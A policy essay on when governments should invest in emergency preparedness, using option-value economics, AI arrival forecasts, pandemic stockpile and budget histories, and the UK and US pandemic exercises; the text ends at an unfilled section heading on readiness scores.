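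Kenneth Arrow and Anthony Fisher identified the value of waiting in 1974, in a paper about land. Fisher (1997), in *Investment Under Uncertainty and Option Value in Environmental Economics*, sets out the problem in its simplest form. Someone must decide whether to develop a piece of wild land now or leave the choice until later, when they will know what each use is worth. They can't undo development. Suppose, with invented numbers, that the land is worth 10 if left alone, and either 0 or 16, with equal chances, if developed. Development is worth 8 on average, so an owner who had to decide today would leave the land alone and have 10. An owner who can wait for the answer will develop if the value turns out to be 16 and otherwise keep the 10, which is worth 13 on average. The ability to wait is worth the difference of 3, or in general

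$$E[\max(A,B)]-\max(E[A],E[B])$$

where *A* and *B* are the values of the two choices and *E* means the average over what might happen.

Avinash Dixit and Robert Pindyck reached the same result for a firm deciding whether to build a factory before it knows what price its product will fetch. Fisher showed that the two formulas are identical. The OECD, an organisation of mostly rich countries that publishes guidance on cost-benefit analysis, says this value exists only if the outcome is uncertain, the decision is irreversible, and waiting brings new information.

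A government facing a danger may be unable to undo either its spending or the harm. In *Optimal Timing Problems in Environmental Economics*, Pindyck (2001) considers a policy that would stop a pollutant at an unrecoverable cost of $2 billion. Firms emit 300,000 tons a year, each ton in the environment does $20 of damage a year, and 2% of the stock breaks down naturally each year. The usual comparison of costs and benefits favours acting now, because the avoided damage is worth $2.5 billion. But suppose the damage is equally likely to be $10 or $30 a ton, people will learn which in ten years, and the policy would not be worth its cost at $10.

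| Case | Saving from waiting ten years | Extra damage from waiting | Better choice |
|---|---|---|---|
| Damage of $10 or $30, 2% breaks down each year | $1.33 billion | $1.24 billion | Wait |
| Damage of $10 or $30, 1% breaks down each year | $1.33 billion | $1.49 billion | Act now |
| Damage of $0 or $40, 2% breaks down each year | $1.33 billion | $0.82 billion | Wait |

Acting now is better when the harm lasts longer. Wider uncertainty increases the advantage of waiting when the average damage is the same, even though the worst outcome is worse. A government that waits can still act if the news is bad. If the news is good, it has avoided spending $2 billion unnecessarily, and the better the news, the more it would have regretted spending the money.

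Waiting therefore makes sense when a government is buying something expensive and specialised, expects to learn soon whether it needs it, and would lose little in the meantime. Preparing early is better when the danger could arrive before the information does, when the harm would be permanent, or when the capacity takes longer to build than any warning would allow. A government gains little by waiting to build vaccine factories. It saves a year of costs, but another year without a pandemic gives planners almost no information about when the next one will come. With AI, a government can learn a lot in a year about which systems it will face and how companies run them.

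### An example with AI

Consider a government that might build a reserve for AI emergencies, consisting of trained investigators, computing power they can use at once, and contracts with cloud companies. All the numbers here are illustrative. The reserve costs $10 billion to set up (*K*) and $1 billion a year to run (*m*). In a serious emergency it would prevent $200 billion of losses (*B*), about what COVID-19 cost the world every six days on Castillo and colleagues' estimate. The discount rate (*r*) is 4%. Under the break-even rule for vaccine factories, building early pays if the annual probability of the emergency is above

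$$\frac{m+rK}{B-K}=\frac{1+0.4}{200-10}\approx 0.7\%$$

The government can also read this as a choice about a single year. If it delays for a year, it saves $1.4 billion and runs a risk *p* of losing $190 billion. Now suppose there is a chance *q* that news during the year will show the reserve to be the wrong kind. Delay then also saves the government from wasting the set-up cost with probability *q*, and the reserve would have helped only with probability 1 − *q*. The threshold becomes

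$$\frac{m+(r+q)K}{(1-q)(B-K)}$$

If *q* is 20%, the threshold is about 2.2%, three times as high. Most of the increase comes from the value of waiting, and the rest from the chance that the reserve would not have helped in an emergency that year.

AI preparations also go out of date, and much faster than a vaccine plant, which Glennerster and colleagues assumed would depreciate by 8% a year. Tests of what AI models can do are the clearest example. Sarma and colleagues report that leading tests often stop being informative within two years of release, because the best models all score near the top. On a set of exam questions in 57 subjects published in 2020, the best-known model of the time scored about 43% and human experts about 90%. By 2023 a newer model had reached 86%. An emergency plan written for one type of system could go out of date as quickly.

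If half of the reserve goes out of date each year, the government must spend another $5 billion a year to maintain it. The threshold is then

$$\frac{1+0.4+5}{190}\approx 3.4\%$$

If only 10% goes out of date each year, the threshold is 1.3%.

Most of the forecasts described earlier give a median date, which converts to a constant annual probability of $1-0.5^{1/n}$, where *n* is the number of years from 2026 to that date. The table also includes a forecast by the philosopher Toby Ord, who told the podcast host Robert Wiblin in August 2026 that his median for transformative AI was 2038.

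| Forecast | Annual probability | Above 0.7%? | Above 3.4%? |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI researchers: full automation of labour, 2116 | 0.8% | Barely | No |
| LEAP experts: AGI, 20% chance by 2039 | just under 2% | Yes | No |
| LEAP experts: change as large as agriculture or larger, 35% by 2040 | 3% | Yes | No |
| AI researchers: machines better at every task, 2047 | 3.2% | Yes | Just short |
| Ord: transformative AI, 2038 | 5.6% | Yes | Yes |
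| Metaculus users: AGI, about 2033 | 9.4% | Yes | Yes |
| AI Futures Project: AI able to replace a leading company's researchers, 2027 | about 50% | Yes | Yes |

All of these forecasts are above the lower threshold, so people who disagree about the date by decades could still agree to build a reserve that lasts. If half of the reserve would go out of date each year, whether to build it depends on whose forecast the government believes.

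This comparison overstates the case for early building, because the forecasts are for the arrival of a technology and the reserve is useful only in an emergency. If one arrival in ten causes an emergency that the reserve could limit, every probability in the table falls to a tenth of its value. Only the forecasts from Metaculus and the AI Futures Project would then exceed 0.7%, and only the AI Futures Project's would exceed 3.4%. The loss avoided matters just as much. If the reserve prevented $50 billion of losses instead of $200 billion, the threshold would be 3.5% even if nothing went out of date.

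A government can do better by buying the parts of the reserve at different times. Sarma and colleagues expect investments in institutions, such as technical expertise and forums for international coordination, to keep their value even if AI research takes a new direction. Legal powers and working relationships with cloud companies probably last as well. Tools built for particular models do not last, but a government can usually buy them quickly, so it could wait until it has a better idea of what it will face. It could also lower the cost of holding computing power in reserve by renting it to researchers between emergencies, as vaccine manufacturers would rent out spare factories.

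### Should governments plan for early or late arrival?

A government that has settled its total budget must still decide whether to spend it on measures that would help if transformative AI came within a few years, or on measures that would help only later. Sarma and colleagues give the usual argument for concentrating on early arrival. If transformative AI comes in the early 2030s and nobody is ready, the harm could be severe. If it comes in 2050, the government has only paid too early for technical staff and testing facilities it would have wanted anyway.

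They also give the case against. Money spent on a speculative emergency is not available for present problems, and rules written too early could protect large companies from smaller rivals or discourage useful research. These losses are easy to overlook because nobody can count the inventions that were never made. The argument for caution also sets no limit on spending, since an official could defend almost any expense by pointing to a possible catastrophe.

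Forethought's *Short Timelines Aren't Obviously Higher-Leverage* (2026), a research note by Will MacAskill and Mia Taylor, distinguishes the probability of each arrival date from leverage, which is how much good a given effort would do if AI arrived then. This debate often confuses the two, and a planner should multiply them. Preparing for later arrival can deserve more money even if leverage is higher when AI comes soon, as people often assume because few others will have prepared. Suppose, with invented numbers, that there is a 20% chance of arrival within five years and that money spent on that case does three times as much good as money spent on later arrival. Early arrival then has a weight of 0.6 and later arrival a weight of 0.8, so the later case should still get more of the money. MacAskill and Taylor call the note rough and say they have limited confidence in its conclusions.

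It also matters how useful preparation for one arrival date would be if the event came at another. A commenter on the forum version of Ord's essay *Broad Timelines* expects most work aimed at early arrival to be useful later too, with little harm done, but thinks work aimed at late arrival would help less if arrival came early. The first claim seems right for emergency staff, who are useful in any year, but it is less true of emergency rules, which can be hard to repeal.

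In Forethought's *Broad Timelines*, Ord argues that the evidence cannot pin down a single date for transformative AI and that people should plan a portfolio of work across the whole range of possible dates. He told Wiblin that governments should hedge against early arrival while also building treaties and institutions that may take many years. If a treaty takes ten years to negotiate, there is a 74% chance that transformative AI will not have arrived by the time it is ready, assuming the 3% annual chance of arrival implied by LEAP's experts. At the Metaculus rate the chance is still 37%, so even people who expect transformative AI soon have reason to start slow projects now.

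In *What timelines to act on*, Delaney suggests that people in AI companies and key government jobs concentrate on very early arrival and students on later dates, even if they all hold the same forecast. A government could divide its departments in a similar way, with emergency planners preparing for next year and diplomats working on agreements for the 2040s. Both groups need to start now. The government can delay purchases that are quick to make and soon go out of date, but only if it is watching closely enough to make them in time.

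### When nobody agrees on the probabilities

Some critics object that these estimates mean little because every input is a guess. Lashkari points out that Jones treats AI as a risk with known odds when it is closer to Knightian uncertainty. Jones also cites a survey of AI researchers, and Lashkari quotes critics who think its questions encourage worried answers by assuming that AI is an existential danger. Jones's baseline risk of 1% is well below the survey's median, which partly protects him from this objection, but he has no survey to support his assumptions about effectiveness.

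Lashkari suggests one alternative, acting on the worst set of probabilities that seems plausible. This does not settle the budget either, because a planner could fear that the danger is large, which is a reason to spend more, or that safety spending does nothing, which is a reason to spend less. If the planner assumes both, the best budget in Jones's model is zero, since money that cannot reduce the risk is better spent on something else.

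A government often needs to know only whether a probability is above some low figure. Shulman and Thornley use this argument in *How Much Should Governments Pay to Prevent Catastrophes?* They propose measures against nuclear war, pandemics and AI disasters that would cost the United States less than $400 billion over a decade. If the measures cut the chance of a global catastrophe, one that kills at least 5 billion people, by 0.1 percentage points, they would save 181,500 American lives on average. That is worth $646 billion, even at the lowest official value of a life, $7 million, and with the benefit discounted for ten years at the highest official rate, 7% a year.

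They allow up to $10 billion for research on AI safety and governance. At the same valuation, that spending would pay for itself if it lowered the chance of a global catastrophe by about 1 in 65,000. Someone who thinks most published estimates of AI risk are far too high could still accept this argument.

One weakness of the argument is that Shulman and Thornley support the 0.1 points mainly by saying that it is a low bar and seems plausible to them. They have better evidence for pandemics. COVID-19 cost the United States an estimated $16 trillion, so cutting the annual probability of such a pandemic from 1% to 0.8% is worth $32 billion a year, and officials can compare the 1% with the historical record. For AI, a sceptic can doubt that the spending would reduce the risk at all, or suspect that it would raise it, for instance if safety research also helped companies build more powerful systems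 sooner. Setting a low threshold does not resolve that doubt, because it assumes that the money helps at least a little.

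## Why does preparedness funding fall between crises?

Even when the case for preparing is strong, governments usually spend heavily during an epidemic, then cut back or fail to replace what they used. Health researchers call this the cycle of panic and neglect. In *Responding to Pandemic Risk*, Sharma, Bertozzi and colleagues think the cycle has become harder to break since COVID-19, because the pandemic left many people tired of health measures or hostile to them. They also cite a model that gives a 20% chance of another respiratory pandemic as deadly as COVID-19 within ten years, about twice what Marani's rate implies.

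### The masks that nobody replaced

The United States keeps emergency medical supplies in the Strategic National Stockpile, which Congress first funded in 1998. Its best-known shortage was of N95 respirators, close-fitting masks that filter out about 95% of airborne particles. The government had bought them with emergency money that Congress authorised in 2007 and 2009, according to The Press Democrat's *Face masks in the national stockpile have not been substantially replenished*, and officials sent out 85 million during the 2009 swine flu pandemic. The manufacturers' trade group urged the government to restock that summer. By late February 2020 the stockpile held about 12 million, a seventh of the number sent out in 2009.

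The news organisation ProPublica traced the shortage to budget fights in Congress. In 2011 the Obama administration asked for $655 million for the stockpile, about 10% more than the year before, to replace supplies used during the swine flu pandemic. Republicans had just won the House of Representatives on a promise to cut spending, and Congress settled on $534 million. The following year, under automatic cuts across the government, the administration itself asked for only $486 million. If funding had stayed at its 2010 level until Obama left office, the stockpile would have received $321 million more.

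Officials might not have spent the extra money on masks. A former director of the stockpile told Congress that, when money was short, the committee advising on purchases recommended leaving out goods that hospitals could normally buy. It preferred drugs against anthrax or smallpox, which only the government would order. This made sense for a local attack, but in a pandemic hospitals around the world need masks at the same time.

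HHS Office of Inspector General's *The Strategic National Stockpile Was Not Positioned To Respond Effectively* (2023), an audit by the health department's watchdog, describes how Congress and successive administrations kept adding to the stockpile's duties, from bioterrorism to hurricanes, influenza and Ebola, while its yearly budget stayed fairly flat. Each new product also had to be stored, guarded and replaced when it expired. Until 2018 the stockpile belonged to the Centers for Disease Control and Prevention (CDC), whose officials could not ask for more stockpile money without taking it from another CDC programme.

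In March 2020, stockpile staff shipped about 90% of the relevant supplies in two weeks. Fortune (2020) reported that the health department placed its first bulk order for masks on 12 March, with large deliveries not due until the end of April. Congress gave the stockpile $17 billion that month, about 24 times its yearly budget. By then the stockpile could not buy masks quickly at any price, because other countries and American states were bidding for the same ones.

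### American budgets since the pandemic

COVID-19 did raise the stockpile's regular budget, from $705 million in 2020 to $1 billion in 2026, an increase of about 40% before inflation. The figures below come from the *FY 2027 President's Budget Request* for the Administration for Strategic Preparedness and Response (ASPR), the part of the health department that now runs the stockpile. The 2027 column shows the president's request, and Congress can give more or less.

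| Millions of dollars | 2025 | 2026 | 2027 request |
|---|---|---|---|
| Development of vaccines, drugs and tests (BARDA) | 1,015 | 1,050 | 654 |
| Purchases of new products against major threats (Project BioShield) | 825 | 850 | 725 |
| Strategic National Stockpile | 980 | 1,000 | 938 |
| Pandemic influenza | 308 | 308 | 308 |
| Pandemic preparedness and biodefence | 10 | 10 | 327 |

The request would cut the first three lines by $582 million and raise the last by $317 million. Officials did not adjust the table for activities that move between lines, so part of the cut to BARDA may be a transfer. The net cut to the agency is $356 million, according to AABB's *President Trump Proposes Cuts to HHS Funding in 2027 Budget* (2026). About two-thirds of that comes from ending a $240 million programme that helps hospitals prepare, though the administration says the CDC would take over related work.

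A better sign of neglect is the gap between these budgets and what the agencies say they need. ASPR (2026) acknowledged in July that the stockpile's budget had not kept pace with the cost of its full list of requirements. CIDRAP's *Federal health agencies say they need a big funding bump* reports that the agencies put the stockpile's 2027 needs at $2.1 billion, more than twice what the president requested. Agencies have a reason to draw up long lists, so the gap may overstate the neglect.

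The law behind these programmes has also lapsed. Congress passed the Pandemic and All-Hazards Preparedness Act (PAHPA) in 2006 and renewed it in 2013 and 2019, but its core provisions expired in 2023. Congress has kept most of the programmes going through temporary spending bills. According to *The Future of PAHPA and National Public Health Preparedness* (Murphy, 2026), a December 2024 spending package included a renewal, but Congress removed the renewal after the incoming Trump team objected to the size of the package. Two members of the House, one from each party, introduced a new version on 24 November 2026 (Trahan, *Trahan Dunn Introduce The Protecting Americans from All-Hazards Preparedness Act*, 2026). Hospitals and manufacturers have therefore spent three years unsure which programmes will continue.

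### The cancelled vaccine projects

On 5 August 2025 the health secretary, Robert F. Kennedy Jr., ended 22 federal projects to develop mRNA vaccines, worth nearly $500 million. His department cancelled contracts with Emory University and the company Tiba Biotech, removed mRNA work from others, and turned down proposals from Pfizer and Sanofi, but let a few contracts near completion continue. Kennedy argued that mRNA vaccines do not protect effectively against infections such as COVID-19 and influenza, and said the money would go to other types of vaccine, including those made from whole viruses.

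He is partly right, because protection against COVID-19 infection does fade as the virus changes. But even on the lowest estimate mentioned earlier, the vaccines prevented many deaths. For preparedness, the main advantage of mRNA is that manufacturers can redesign a vaccine quickly. A government that gives up the technology because of how it performs against COVID-19 will lose time when it needs a vaccine for a new virus.

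Panic and neglect does not describe the end of some mRNA contracts in 2025 very well, because people had not forgotten about mRNA vaccines. The Washington Post's *RFK Jr. announces end to some mRNA contracts* (2025) notes that President Trump, whose first administration paid for the vaccines, once called them a "modern-day miracle". But the pandemic had made the technology politically divisive, and a programme can lose its money for that reason while the public is still paying attention.

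### The Pandemic Fund and Britain's £1 billion

Poorer countries depend partly on donors, who set up the Pandemic Fund at the World Bank in 2022 to pay for laboratories, disease surveillance and trained staff. Devex's *Pandemic preparedness fund launches with $1.4 billion in pledges* put the yearly financing gap the fund was meant to help close at $10.5 billion. Two years later, after a pledging event in Brazil, new pledges had reached $982 million against a target of $2 billion (Devex's *Pandemic Fund secures nearly half of its $2 billion target*).

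By March 2026 donors had committed nearly $3 billion to the Pandemic Fund since it began, enough to cover the estimated gap in preparedness funding for three and a half months. The fund's *Strengthening Global Health Security* (2026) reports that countries applied for more than six times the money available. The fund had awarded $1.4 billion in grants, and it counts another $10.1 billion from other lenders and the countries themselves, though some of that would probably have been spent anyway. In September 2026 governments at the United Nations again promised sustained investment, according to WHO's *World leaders renew commitment to protect the world from future pandemics* (2026).

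In March 2026, the UK government announced £1 billion for health protection (UK government, *£1 billion invested in health protection as new Pandemic Strategy published*). Very little of it looks new. The government did not describe the money as additional, and the strategy (UK government, 2026) places it within the period of the 2025 Spending Review, in which the Treasury had set every department's budget nine months earlier. The health department most likely added up what it already planned to spend on health protection, a category wider than pandemics. The strategy separately counts £250 million for a new biosecurity centre in Harlow, which will not be fully open until 2038. Any money after the current period is "subject to future spending reviews".

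The £1 billion is still worthwhile, since most governments don't keep pandemic budgets level a few years after a pandemic. But it is hard to tell from the announcement whether Britain is spending more on pandemics than it was in 2024.

### Why the money falls

A minister can't easily show voters an outbreak that preparation kept from spreading. Some programmes do try to measure success. The Pandemic Fund, for example, tracks whether countries detect an outbreak within seven days, report it within one more and complete the first response within another seven. Of 31 outbreaks it tracked, 52% met those targets. Such figures help officials defend a budget, but few voters see them.

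The best-known evidence on voters is *Myopic Voters and Natural Disaster Policy*, a 2009 study by political scientists Andrew Healy and Neil Malhotra. They compared county results in American presidential elections from 1988 to 2004 with federal spending on disaster relief and preparedness. The president's party gained votes where the government had spent more on relief, but made no measurable gain where it had spent more on preparedness. Healy and Malhotra estimated that each dollar spent on preparedness prevented about $15 of later damage.

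The study covers storms, floods and similar disasters, so it may not carry over fully to pandemics. Relief money also goes to particular families, who know they received it, while a county's preparedness grant is small and few residents hear of it. Voters may be unaware of prevention spending rather than indifferent to it, in which case better publicity would help. Either way, a politician deciding on next year's budget has little electoral incentive to fund prevention.

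Annual budgeting makes things worse because lawmakers must weigh a danger that may not arrive for decades against the needs of patients who are ill now, and they must do so every year. Denny Rehberg, the Republican who chaired the committee responsible for the stockpile's budget in 2011, defended the cuts by telling ProPublica that nobody could have predicted the need. "You tell me what's going to happen in 2030," he said, and he would pass it on to Congress. Preparedness is meant for events whose timing nobody can predict, so requiring a prediction before funding it would rule out nearly all of it.

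Governments also take staff from preparedness when another emergency comes up. Hallett found that British officials slowed or stopped work on pandemic plans in 2018 and 2019 to prepare for leaving the European Union without a deal. Some former ministers told her inquiry that the Brexit work had also helped, for example by improving their knowledge of medicine supplies. That is plausible, but the work did not provide contact tracers. A reorganisation did similar damage in the United States, where the committee that advises on the stockpile did not meet from 2018 to 2020, so staff were still buying supplies based on a review completed in 2016.

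### Funding designed to last

Legislators have tried several ways to protect money from the cycle. The most ambitious was Project BioShield. In 2004 Congress set aside about $5.6 billion to spend over the following ten years on drugs and vaccines against biological, chemical, radiological and nuclear attacks. Small companies would not develop an anthrax treatment whose only customer was the government unless they believed the government would still have money to buy it when it was ready.

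The BioShield fund outlasted the change from President Bush to President Obama, and companies delivered products. But one Congress cannot bind the next, and over the decade legislators moved more than a third of the money to other programmes. Since 2014 Congress has funded BioShield year by year. BioShield also paid only for the first purchase, so replacements for expired products had to come from the stockpile's own annual budget.

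A more modest option is to grant money that does not expire. Of the $308 million a year for pandemic influenza, $280 million stays available until officials spend it, so they don't have to rush to use it each September. That amount was the same in 2025, 2026 and the 2027 request. Removing the deadline protects money already granted but not next year's funding, and inflation reduces the value of a fixed sum.

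Long contracts have a mixed record. Britain signed a ten-year partnership with Moderna in 2022 under a Conservative government, and the company built a vaccine plant in Oxfordshire. The Labour government that took office in 2024 has kept the partnership and cites it as evidence of readiness. In the United States, federal agencies can generally end a contract when they no longer want the work, and they cancelled mRNA contracts after President Trump succeeded President Biden. A finished factory that employs people is probably harder to cancel than research still under way.

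Trump closed a White House pandemic unit in 2018. Congress responded in 2022 by creating the Office of Pandemic Preparedness and Response Policy by law, so that a president could not simply abolish it. The office had 15 staff in 2024, but by mid-2025 they had all left, as had the official Trump appointed to lead it. It stayed empty for about a year, until the administration put one health official in charge in July 2026, according to NOTUS's *The White House Is Back in the Pandemic Preparedness Game. Barely*. A White House spokesperson said other councils were handling the work.

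| Design | Example | After a change of government |
|---|---|---|
| Ten years of money in advance | Project BioShield, 2004 | Survived, but Congress diverted part of it and did not repeat it |
| Money that does not expire | US pandemic influenza fund | Survived at the same yearly amount |
| Long manufacturing contract | UK and Moderna, 2022 | Survived |
| Research contracts | US mRNA projects | Cancelled within seven months |
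| Office created by law | White House pandemic office | Survived in law, with no staff for a year |
| Agency created by law, with its own budget | ASPR and BARDA, 2006 | Survived four changes of president, with a large cut to BARDA proposed for 2027 |

These are single cases, and the Moderna partnership may have lasted mainly because both major British parties wanted it. Still, the designs that held up best had a supplier or an established workforce with an interest in defending them, and the White House office had neither. The stockpile committee also shows that a legal duty alone does little, since Congress wrote the committee into law in 2019, during the period when it was not meeting.

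### The budgets of government AI institutes

In 2023, governments began setting up bodies to test advanced AI. These are the closest AI counterpart to a standing preparedness agency. The three best known had the following arrangements at the start of 2026.

| | UK AI Security Institute | US Center for AI Standards and Innovation | EU AI Office |
|---|---|---|---|
| Where it sits | Science department | National Institute of Standards and Technology, in the Commerce Department | European Commission |
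| Legal basis | Ministers' decision | Department's decision | Commission decision, with duties under the EU's AI Act |
| Money | About £66 million a year | Up to $10 million in the 2024 spending law | €46.5 million at launch, from existing programmes |
| How far ahead it is planned | To 2029, in the 2025 Spending Review | One year at a time | To 2027, within the EU's seven-year budget |

In all three cases, a later government could withdraw the money. Britain comes closest to secure funding, since the Spending Review allotted the institute £240 million over several years. But ministers can reopen a spending review, and Parliament still votes the money annually. In 2024 ministers said they intended to give the institute a basis in law, but it still had none at the start of 2026.

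The EU office has the firmest legal position. The AI Act requires the Commission to supervise the most capable general-purpose models, which it does through the office. The Commission cannot drop that duty unless the European Parliament and member governments change the law. But they have not guaranteed the office a set number of staff, and the White House pandemic office shows why that matters. The American centre has the weakest legal position and the least protection for its staffing. Members of Congress proposed bills in 2024 to give it a basis in law, but none passed.

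The British and American institutes both survived changes of government, but with new names and priorities. In February 2025, Labour changed "Safety" to "Security" in the British institute's title, reflecting a shift towards national security. In June, the Trump administration renamed the US AI Safety Institute the Center for AI Standards and Innovation, reflecting a shift towards competitiveness. Labour kept the British institute but, soon after taking office, shelved £1.3 billion of computing projects that the Conservatives had promised, including a supercomputer in Edinburgh that it revived the following year.

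### Could AI go through the same cycle?

Unlike pandemics, which drop out of the news for years at a time, AI stays in the news. Companies release new models every few weeks, hundreds of millions of people use them, and private investment keeps rising. Legislators in 2026 are unlikely to forget about AI the way legislators forgot about masks after the 2009 flu pandemic.

News about AI is constant, but it is mostly about products, share prices and jobs, and little of it concerns whether a government could respond to an AI emergency. Private investment goes mainly into building more capable systems. Companies do pay for safety research, but no company has a reason to fund government investigators or a plan for shutting down a rival's model. The political incentives that Healy and Malhotra found would apply to AI too, because a minister gets no credit for an accident that a test prevented. With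 annual budgets, governments would also put off AI preparedness until next year, much as they do with pandemic preparedness.

Rising private spending could even make neglect harder to notice. The stockpile fell behind because its duties grew while its budget stayed flat, and an AI institute can fall behind in the same way. It has to compete for researchers with companies that pay far more, and test increasingly numerous and complicated models. On a flat budget, it would test a smaller share of them each year.

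Interest in AI has also collapsed before. In 1973 a report by the mathematician James Lighthill criticised the field's progress, and British funding for AI research fell sharply. If investors lost money on AI today, ministers might conclude that the danger had been exaggerated along with the profits. But the models already in use would remain, and researchers would still know how to build better ones.

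An AI emergency could bring the opposite problem, a lot of money at short notice. The $17 billion of March 2020 could not buy masks that factories had not made. Similarly, a sudden grant to an AI institute could not buy experienced evaluators or working relationships with companies, which take years to develop. To avoid this, a government could copy the designs that lasted longest. For example, multi-year contracts for computing power and testing would give suppliers a reason to defend the budget. The risk is that the suppliers would often be the companies the institute is supposed to examine.

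## Do exercises and readiness scores show whether a government is prepared?

Governments run exercises to test things a budget can't show, such as whether ministers know who decides what and whether masks would reach the hospitals that need them. Outside experts score whole countries by checking which laws, laboratories and plans they have. In 2019 the United States and Britain came first and second in the best-known ranking, but officials in both countries already had exercise reports that described much of what would go wrong the following year.

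### Three exercises before COVID-19

In February 2016, health officials met in London for Exercise Alice, which simulated a MERS outbreak in England. The scenario began with three patients in hospital and grew to 50 confirmed cases with about 650 possible contacts. Participants debated whether to quarantine people by law or ask them to isolate at home, and whether to house them in hotels, as South Korea had done during its 2015 outbreak. According to Hallett, the exercise led to 12 actions, including a plan to scale up testing, a briefing paper on South Korea, and a comparison of the costs and benefits of quarantine and self-isolation.

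Exercise Cygnus followed in October 2016 and lasted three days. More than 950 people took part, from 13 government departments, the health service, local emergency planners and six prisons. They acted out four meetings of COBR, the government's crisis committee, in the seventh week of an influenza pandemic that had infected up to half the population and would cause 200,000 to 400,000 excess deaths. The report listed 22 lessons and concluded that Britain's plans and resources were not sufficient for a severe pandemic. Hospitals, for instance, planned to free beds by moving patients into social care, which had no spare capacity.

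The US health department ran the Crimson Contagion exercise between January and August 2019 with 12 states and 19 federal departments and agencies. In the scenario, tourists bring a new influenza virus home from China, 110 million Americans fall ill and 586,000 die. In March 2020, the New York Times described a draft report it had obtained, dated October 2019. In it, officials wrote that the health department lacked the money and clear legal authority to lead the response, that agencies disagreed about their roles, and that states did not know how to request supplies. They also warned that American factories could not make enough protective equipment, needles and syringes.

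All three exercises worked well for finding faults. British officials had been finding the same faults for years. After a SARS exercise in June 2003, they noted problems with contact tracing, quarantine, border checks and protective equipment.

### What happened to the findings

A finding leads to change only when someone is responsible for acting on it, with a deadline and enough staff or money, and someone more senior checks that they have done it. After Exercise Alice, the health department never assigned the 12 actions to anyone. Christopher Wormald, its most senior official, told the Inquiry that staff had carried out some of them in part. They did not complete the paper on South Korea or the planning for quarantine. In September 2020, the department acknowledged that it might have started building testing systems earlier if it had understood more fully how Asian countries had responded.

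In March 2017, officials set up a Pandemic Flu Readiness Board under the Cabinet Office and the health department to take responsibility for the Cygnus findings, with a deadline of early 2018. But the board's work plan left out some of what ministers had asked for. At a committee meeting that February, ministers had discussed asking non-essential workers to stay at home, planning for pandemics with different characteristics, and considering "more radical measures" against transmission, but none of these appeared in the plan.

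By August 2017 the official who ran the Cabinet Office team had warned that the health department had committed too few people to the work. The deadline slipped by a year, and staff then moved to Brexit planning. The board did not meet between November 2018 and November 2019. The ministerial committee above it did not meet after February 2017, so nobody senior was checking regularly. By June 2020, 14 of the 22 lessons were still incomplete. Hancock, the health secretary, told the Inquiry that hearing about the board had reassured him that "essentially everything was in hand".

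Some of the work was useful. Officials had finished a draft pandemic influenza bill, which gave the government a starting point for the Coronavirus Act in March 2020, although the powers in the draft turned out to be too narrow.

American officials had much less time. The first COVID-19 cases appeared in China about two months after the date on the draft report. President Trump had ordered work on better influenza vaccines in September 2019, but that did not address the shortage of masks or the confusion over roles. In mid-March 2020, the White House made the Federal Emergency Management Agency the lead coordinator of the response in place of the health department. Crimson Contagion had raised the question of which agency should lead the year before, but the White House settled it only during the emergency.

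The British exercises also had a gap that better follow-up would not have closed. Alice covered quarantine and contact tracing for only 50 patients. Cygnus simulated a national epidemic but began in the seventh week, too late to stop it. Hallett found that nobody in the health department or its public health agency had considered the two exercises together and asked how Britain might slow a new disease spreading on the scale of Cygnus. No exercise in any of the four nations had included mass testing, mass contact tracing or a lockdown.

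Secrecy made this harder to notice. Only 8 of 42 local resilience forums, the groups of councils and emergency services that plan for disasters, took part in Cygnus. The Local Government Association, which represents councils, learned only in autumn 2022 that Alice had taken place. Its chief executive said councils would have planned differently had they known quarantine might matter.

Hallett therefore recommends a UK-wide pandemic exercise at least every three years, a published report within three months of any civil emergency exercise, and an action plan within six months that names who will do what. She also wants outside experts to challenge the design of exercises. She accepts that exercises are costly, distract ministers from urgent work and may not resemble the emergency that comes.

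### Exercise Pegasus

Britain's next exercise on the scale of Cygnus took place in autumn 2025. The Department of Health and Social Care's *Pandemic Preparedness* (2025), a statement to Parliament, describes the scenario as a new enterovirus that emerges on a fictional island. Enteroviruses usually cause mild illness but can lead to meningitis or paralysis. Every government department took part, and participants dealt with emergence on 18 September, containment on 9 October and mitigation on 30 October. According to the UK government's *Introduction and principles (UK wide)* (2026), the designers deliberately chose a scenario unlike earlier pandemics.

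Exercise Pegasus corrected two faults of Exercise Cygnus. One of its eight objectives was to practise decisions on containing the disease as well as coping with it, according to *Pandemic preparedness & Exercise Pegasus* (Marsh, 2025), a paper for the board of NHS England. The organisers also asked all 38 local resilience forums in England to take part, but only through a workbook, which is a lighter test than playing out the emergency live.

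Pegasus involved 6,000 professionals in each phase and consulted 2,000 members of the public through surveys and focus groups, according to a debate in Hansard (2026), the official record of Parliament. In that debate Baroness Finn, a Conservative, objected that a real pandemic is relentless and exhausting, while Pegasus took place on separate days with weeks between them. The minister, Baroness Anderson, replied that part of the purpose was to make sure processes were in place and people knew one another. That is a sensible aim, but it means Pegasus tested how people make decisions more than how long hospitals and officials could keep going.

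The UK government published some early findings in its pandemic strategy in March 2026. Participants had been unclear about who made which decisions, especially locally. Guidance on infection control was not clear enough for social care. Too few employers could carry out fit testing, which checks that a tight mask seals against the wearer's face. Departments also needed a better way to decide which workers should get protective equipment first.

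Local planners had raised some of these problems before Pegasus began. The MJ's *Pandemic pandemonium* reports that 17 forums complained of inconsistent guidance and a lack of resources in feedback after Exercise Solaris, a tabletop rehearsal for Pegasus. The follow-up to Pegasus is more thorough than the follow-up to Cygnus, but it has weak points.

| | Cygnus, 2016 | Pegasus, 2025 |
|---|---|---|
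| Main finding | Plans could not cope with a severe pandemic | Unclear roles, especially locally, and gaps in infection control |
| Owner | A joint board of two departments | Named departments for most actions |
| Deadline | Early 2018, then missed | Between 2027 and 2030 for most actions |
| Money and staff | Too few staff, who then moved to Brexit planning | About £1 billion for health protection, but no multi-year settlement for local forums by January 2026 |
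| Check | Ministers' committee stopped meeting | Review of the strategy in 2028, and a national exercise every year |

Local responders will not get a clear definition of their roles until 2027 or 2028, two to three years after they reported the problem. The government has committed only to explore how to improve fit testing in the same two years. In the January debate Lord Scriven, a Liberal Democrat, said that forums could not afford to keep the staff they had trained for Pegasus. Baroness Anderson hoped that funding questions would follow later.

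The full report has also been slow to arrive. The UK government's *Pandemic Preparedness Strategy* (2026) promised it for winter 2026, after a fourth phase on recovery planned for that summer, and the government does not appear to have published it by early December. If Hallett's three months ran from the end of live play on 5 November 2025, the report was due in early February 2026. Waiting for the recovery phase makes some sense, but the government wrote its strategy in the meantime, and outsiders could see only the few findings it chose to mention.

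Pegasus also centred on one disease. The House of Lords National Resilience Committee's *Are we ready?* (2026) criticises British plans in general because they treat emergencies one at a time, when several could happen together or one could cause another. It judges the country underprepared.

### Readiness scores and COVID-19 deaths

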